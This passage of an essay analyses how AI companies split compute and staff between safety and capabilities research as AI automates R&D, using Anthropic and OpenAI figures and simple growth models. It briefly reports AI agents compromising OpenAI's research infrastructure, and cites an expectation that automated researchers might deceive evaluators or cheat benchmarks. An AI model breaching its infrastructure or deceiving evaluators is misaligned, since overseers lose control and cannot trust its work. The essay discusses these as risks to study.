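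It is also unclear how much of the 6% is research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the computing power as going toward "safety monitoring". Monitoring 30,000 AI agents makes a company safer today but doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to align the next model.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because, when computing power served safety and capabilities equally, it counted that power as capabilities work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, according to the company, some safety research also relies more on people than on chips. Safety's share of the staff could therefore be well above 6%, but the news reports don't give that share.

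They also don't split Anthropic's R&D Automation Index into safety and capabilities. The index rates how far AI has taken over each part of the company's AI research, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Mint reports that Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If that 26% were mostly capabilities research, automation would already be favoring capabilities, but the single figure can't be used to tell whether it is.

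OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does not report what share of the company's computing power, staff or agent time goes to safety. In mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, or about three-quarters of the total. OpenAI sorts the agents' work by phase, such as designing an experiment, writing code or analyzing results. This doesn't separate safety research from other research, because a test of a model's honesty and a test of a faster training method go through the same phases.

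OpenAI endorses the first premise of the symmetry objection. It writes that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" and gives this as one reason to build such a system. But it adds that nobody can assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

### Why compounding pulls labor toward capabilities

When a company moves a researcher from capabilities to safety, it loses both that researcher's capabilities work and the productivity that work would have added to all later research. Later safety research would also have benefited, so even someone who cares only about safety has a reason to delay safety research.

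The growth model shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.7 per year when everyone works on capabilities, so it doubles about once a year. The company has five years, and one unit of safety work is what its whole staff could do in a year at the starting ability. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Safety work after five years | Ability after five years | Safety work done when ability reaches 10 |
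|---|---|---|---|
| Half the labor on safety throughout | 6.8 | 5.8 | Ability stays below 10 |
| Everyone on capabilities for 3.6 years, then everyone on safety | 17.4 | 12.2 | None |

The late switch produces more than two and a half times as much safety work by the deadline. In this model, the best time to switch is 1/k years before the deadline, or 1.4 years here. If compounding were four times as fast, the best time would be about four months before the deadline.

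This is a serious reply to the symmetry objection. Compounding leaves the ratio of safety to capabilities unchanged only while the division of labor is fixed, and faster compounding gives companies a stronger reason to change that division. Defenders of the objection can still say that the gap comes from allocation, but they have to accept that compounding affects allocation.

The last column of the table shows the weakness of waiting. If an ability of 10 is already dangerous, the company that waits reaches it before doing any safety work. The calculation also assumes that the deadline is fixed and that no safety work has to take a set amount of time.

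Competition also gives companies a reason unrelated to safety to favor capabilities research. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, while one that shifts researchers to safety may fall behind a rival that does not. Anthropic writes that it expects its own figures would shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development, which suggests the present split is partly a response to what other companies do.

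By September 2026, the heads of several companies were publicly discussing a slower pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company described its faster research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, but according to Ghaffary, President Trump rejected new rules. Without rules or an agreement, each company still has to guess what its rivals will do.

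### Whether companies would make the switch

Many plans for building superintelligence safely depend on what Michael Dickens calls "alignment bootstrapping" in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* A company first develops AI powerful enough to do AI research but not yet powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. It then uses this AI to speed up alignment research, hopefully enough to solve every alignment problem. Dickens finds this approach in the plans of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and several individual safety researchers.

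He doubts that companies would take the second step. They already employ many human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. He asks why, if it will make sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it doesn't make sense to put most human researchers on it now. He expects companies to use AI the way they use people, with almost all of it on capabilities.

Dickens also expects that when the first company develops human-level AI, the second will be a few months behind at most. The leader can therefore keep using today's excuse, that it has to advance capabilities to stay ahead, until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

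Companies can reply that today's models are far from dangerous but human-level AI will be close to it, so advancing capabilities further at that point would be too risky. Dickens would find this more convincing if the companies weren't already behaving recklessly. He thinks a company that intends to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now. He allows that a perfectly altruistic company might advance capabilities today and switch to safety at the critical time, but he sees little reason to believe that any real company will.

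A commenter on the post questioned whether the switch is necessary. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment both before and after it has human-level AI. Alignment becomes harder as systems become more capable, but the labor in that 5% becomes more capable too, so 5% might be enough.

The commenter, who also raises the symmetry objection, says that whether 5% will be enough depends on how hard alignment is relative to capabilities, and guesses that the chance of success keeps rising with the resources a company devotes to alignment. The commenter thinks pausing capabilities at roughly human level for even a few years would massively improve the situation, but that such a pause seems unlikely.

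Anthropic's figures fit Dickens's expectation so far. Even on the more favorable reading of the 12%, most of the computing power for AI-driven research went to work other than safety. But his prediction concerns a time when AI is nearly dangerous, and companies might behave differently then. AI labor is also easier to reassign than people. An expert on chips can't become an alignment researcher overnight, but a company can give the next copy of its model a different task. A company could therefore move AI labor into safety research more quickly, and move it out again just as fast.

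### How much a small lead could buy

A company would benefit from switching once it had what Carlsmith, following Leike, calls an "alignment MVP", a safe automated alignment researcher at least as good as the best human experts. The company could then do at least as well as it would with human labor alone, and much faster.

The estimate given earlier, that each month of lead could be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months, comes from a scenario in which a cautious coalition of companies starts a race a few months ahead of its competitors. The coalition keeps that lead as long as it leaks no technology and advances as fast as its competitors will when they reach the same level. When further progress would create a significant risk of an AI takeover, it stops capabilities research and puts everything into alignment until its competitors catch up.

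The amount of work an AI company can do depends on how many copies of its AI it can run. The scenario assumes that the chips used to train the model can produce about 20 million tokens a second, and that 100 tokens of output are worth one second of a human researcher's time. Ten parallel streams of text replace each researcher, and each stream produces 50 tokens a second, so a simulated researcher thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works around the clock, three times as many hours as a person, so a one-month lead gives the company time for 15 months of research.

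These assumptions give about 40,000 simulated researchers. The scenario's figure is lower because its calculation counts a researcher's day as 24 hours in one step and eight in another. This discrepancy matters little compared with the assumption that a second of human research takes 100 tokens, which is more or less made up. If it took 1,000 tokens, the coalition would have a tenth as many simulated researchers.

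Labor on that scale could make a lead of a few months very valuable, but only if the coalition can use it. Suppose that making the next system safe takes 1,000 researcher-years and that a company has a team of 100 researchers. The time needed is:

time = work / (team size × share on safety × speed × usable yield)

The numbers below are invented, and the formula assumes that people can divide the work freely and that no step takes a fixed time.

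| Conditions | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Human speed, whole team on safety, all output usable | 10 years |
| 50 times human speed | 2.4 months |
| 50 times human speed, 40% of output usable | 6 months |
| 50 times human speed, 40% of output usable, a tenth of the team on safety | 5 years |

With a six-month lead, the company finishes just in time if it assigns the whole team. If it assigns a tenth of the team, the work would take five years at 50 times human speed, and finishing in six months would require 500 times human speed. During those five years, the other 90 researchers, also working at 50 times human speed, would do 22,500 researcher-years of capabilities work. By then, the company would have long since replaced the system that the original estimate of 1,000 researcher-years was for.

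### Why a late switch is risky

A company has to judge for itself when the next advance would be too dangerous and it should stop capabilities research. Because every month of delay makes its automated researchers more productive, it has a reason to wait, and to wait a little longer whenever the deadline seems to have moved. The Superalignment pledge is a discouraging precedent, because OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its chips, and stopping capabilities research altogether would be a far greater sacrifice.

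The AI is also more dangerous by the time of the switch than it was when the company decided to wait. The plan works only if AI becomes very useful for alignment before it becomes able to take over, and nobody knows which will come first. A company also needs good evidence that its AI is safe to use, which is a stricter requirement than the AI being safe.

A lead can disappear in other ways. If a competitor steals the model, the coalition loses its whole lead at once and has mainly helped less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. Selling access to a model can leak information about how it works, but a company that doesn't sell access may struggle to pay for the next training run. The coalition may also lose part of its lead before the switch because it takes more care than its rivals.

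On the other hand, a lead gives a company time to use methods that would be too slow for normal business. With six months to spare, it can have people check results at length, or train AI on how it reasons instead of only on whether the outcome looks good. Safety research done beforehand also makes the lead more useful, because the company will have clearer problems to give its AI and better ways to recognize progress. This is a reason not to leave safety work entirely until the end, even for someone who expects most of it to happen then.

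In a discussion of Google DeepMind's approach, one participant accepted that the company intends to use AI alongside people in its safety work, rather than leave the work to AI. But the participant worried that developers have no plan that extends to really dangerous systems, and so will end up relying heavily on AI by default. On this account, a company would switch to AI late without deciding to, because it had run out of time to do anything else.

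### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Moving labor to safety doesn't always slow capabilities. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers proposed the method in 2017 to get AI to do what people want. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* points out that five years later it proved crucial to making language models useful.

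The essay expects the same of automated researchers. An AI has many ways to exploit a flawed method of judging research, so developers need alignment research to build an automated researcher at all. If that alignment work fails, the essay expects the first such systems to deceive their evaluators clumsily, get caught and prove useless, which would give society more time. The essay would count this as a good outcome.

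Spillover weakens the effect of moving labor to safety but doesn't cancel it. For example, a company might have 20 researchers on safety and 80 on capabilities, with each safety researcher also advancing capabilities half as much as a capabilities researcher does. Capabilities research then gets the equivalent of 90 researchers, so the ratio of safety to capabilities labor is 20 to 90, or 0.22. Moving 20 capabilities researchers to safety raises the ratio to 40 to 80, or 0.5. Without spillover, the same move would raise it from 0.25 to 0.67.

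A single safety project can still make matters worse. If a company produces four units of capabilities for each unit of safety, a project that yields six units of capabilities and one of safety lowers the company's ratio of safety to capabilities. It is hard to tell whether training from human feedback was such a project, since nobody knows how models would have developed without it.

Competition also pushes companies toward the safety work with the most spillover, because they give up little by funding research that improves their products. Research on a danger that no customer will notice lacks that advantage when companies allocate chips. Anthropic's way of counting leaves out some of this useful overlap. If, hypothetically, another 20% of its research compute served safety and capabilities equally, someone could report safety's share as either 6% or 26% for the same experiments.

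Some people working on automated alignment think the worry that their work will also help companies automate AI research is overblown. One argues that the companies are already automating AI research as fast as they can, so holding back automated alignment would only leave alignment further behind. This argument is persuasive for tools the companies would build anyway, but less so for methods they haven't thought of.

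*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* suggests working on benchmarks for honesty, stable goals and other aspects of alignment. Automated researchers could later optimize for these as they do for capability scores. It concedes that such benchmarks would have to withstand systems searching for ways to cheat them, and that people would probably need capable and trustworthy AI to keep updating them.

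### Proposals to change the split

The simplest proposal is for companies to commit a fixed percentage of their computing power to automated safety research. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed how measuring computing power could make it possible, for example, to reserve resources for safety and limit the share available to AI research agents. The Superalignment pledge shows that such a commitment has to specify what total the percentage refers to, when the company must deliver, and who outside the company can check. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and suggests that other companies regularly publish comparable measurements.

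Another proposal would give safety researchers a head start by having a company use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The benefit depends on how the company uses its chips during that month. Suppose a company normally uses 10% of its computing power for safety and releases a model every three months, and each model is 1.5 times as productive as the last.

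| Rule for the first month of each model (invented numbers) | Ratio of safety to capabilities output over three months |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.11 |
| New model only for safety, capabilities research continues on the old model | 0.13 |
| New model only for safety, all computing power goes to safety | 0.67 |

If capabilities research continues with the previous model, the head start raises the ratio by about an eighth. To make a large difference, the company also has to move computing power away from capabilities research, which then loses one month in every three.

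One researcher has suggested a "Responsible Automation Policy" that would slow the step between training a model and using it inside the company. Existing safety policies often focus on public release, but a model can speed up capabilities research before any customer sees it. The researcher wants companies to commit firmly to stopping under specific conditions, rather than rely on their judgment at the time.

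None of these measures removes the fear of falling behind. A verifiable global slowdown or pause might, and Anthropic wants that option, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If rivals had to stop too, a company could move its researchers to safety work without losing its position. The agreement would still have to cover what companies do with the chips freed from the restricted work.

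### Where OpenAI's computing power went during its pause

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 give some evidence about how AI companies divide labor and compute between capabilities and safety research. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

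The computing power the company used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power its new model Astra still received went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. The pause therefore changed the mix of work on Astra, although much of the change came from other work stopping. Testing whether a training environment is secure is also a narrow kind of safety work.

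On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the combined computing power before the restriction, and that the total fell by about 2%.

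OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models the restriction didn't cover, and says colleagues' accounts support this. OpenAI doesn't break down the new work into safety and capabilities, so the chips may have gone to either. The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning and don't show what the researchers themselves worked on.

They do show how little restricting one model reduces research overall. OpenAI concludes that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", and that discussions about the pace of AI should include how best to use the computing power a restriction frees. A safety-only month would have the same problem, because researchers who lost access to the new model would still have the old one and the chips to run it on.
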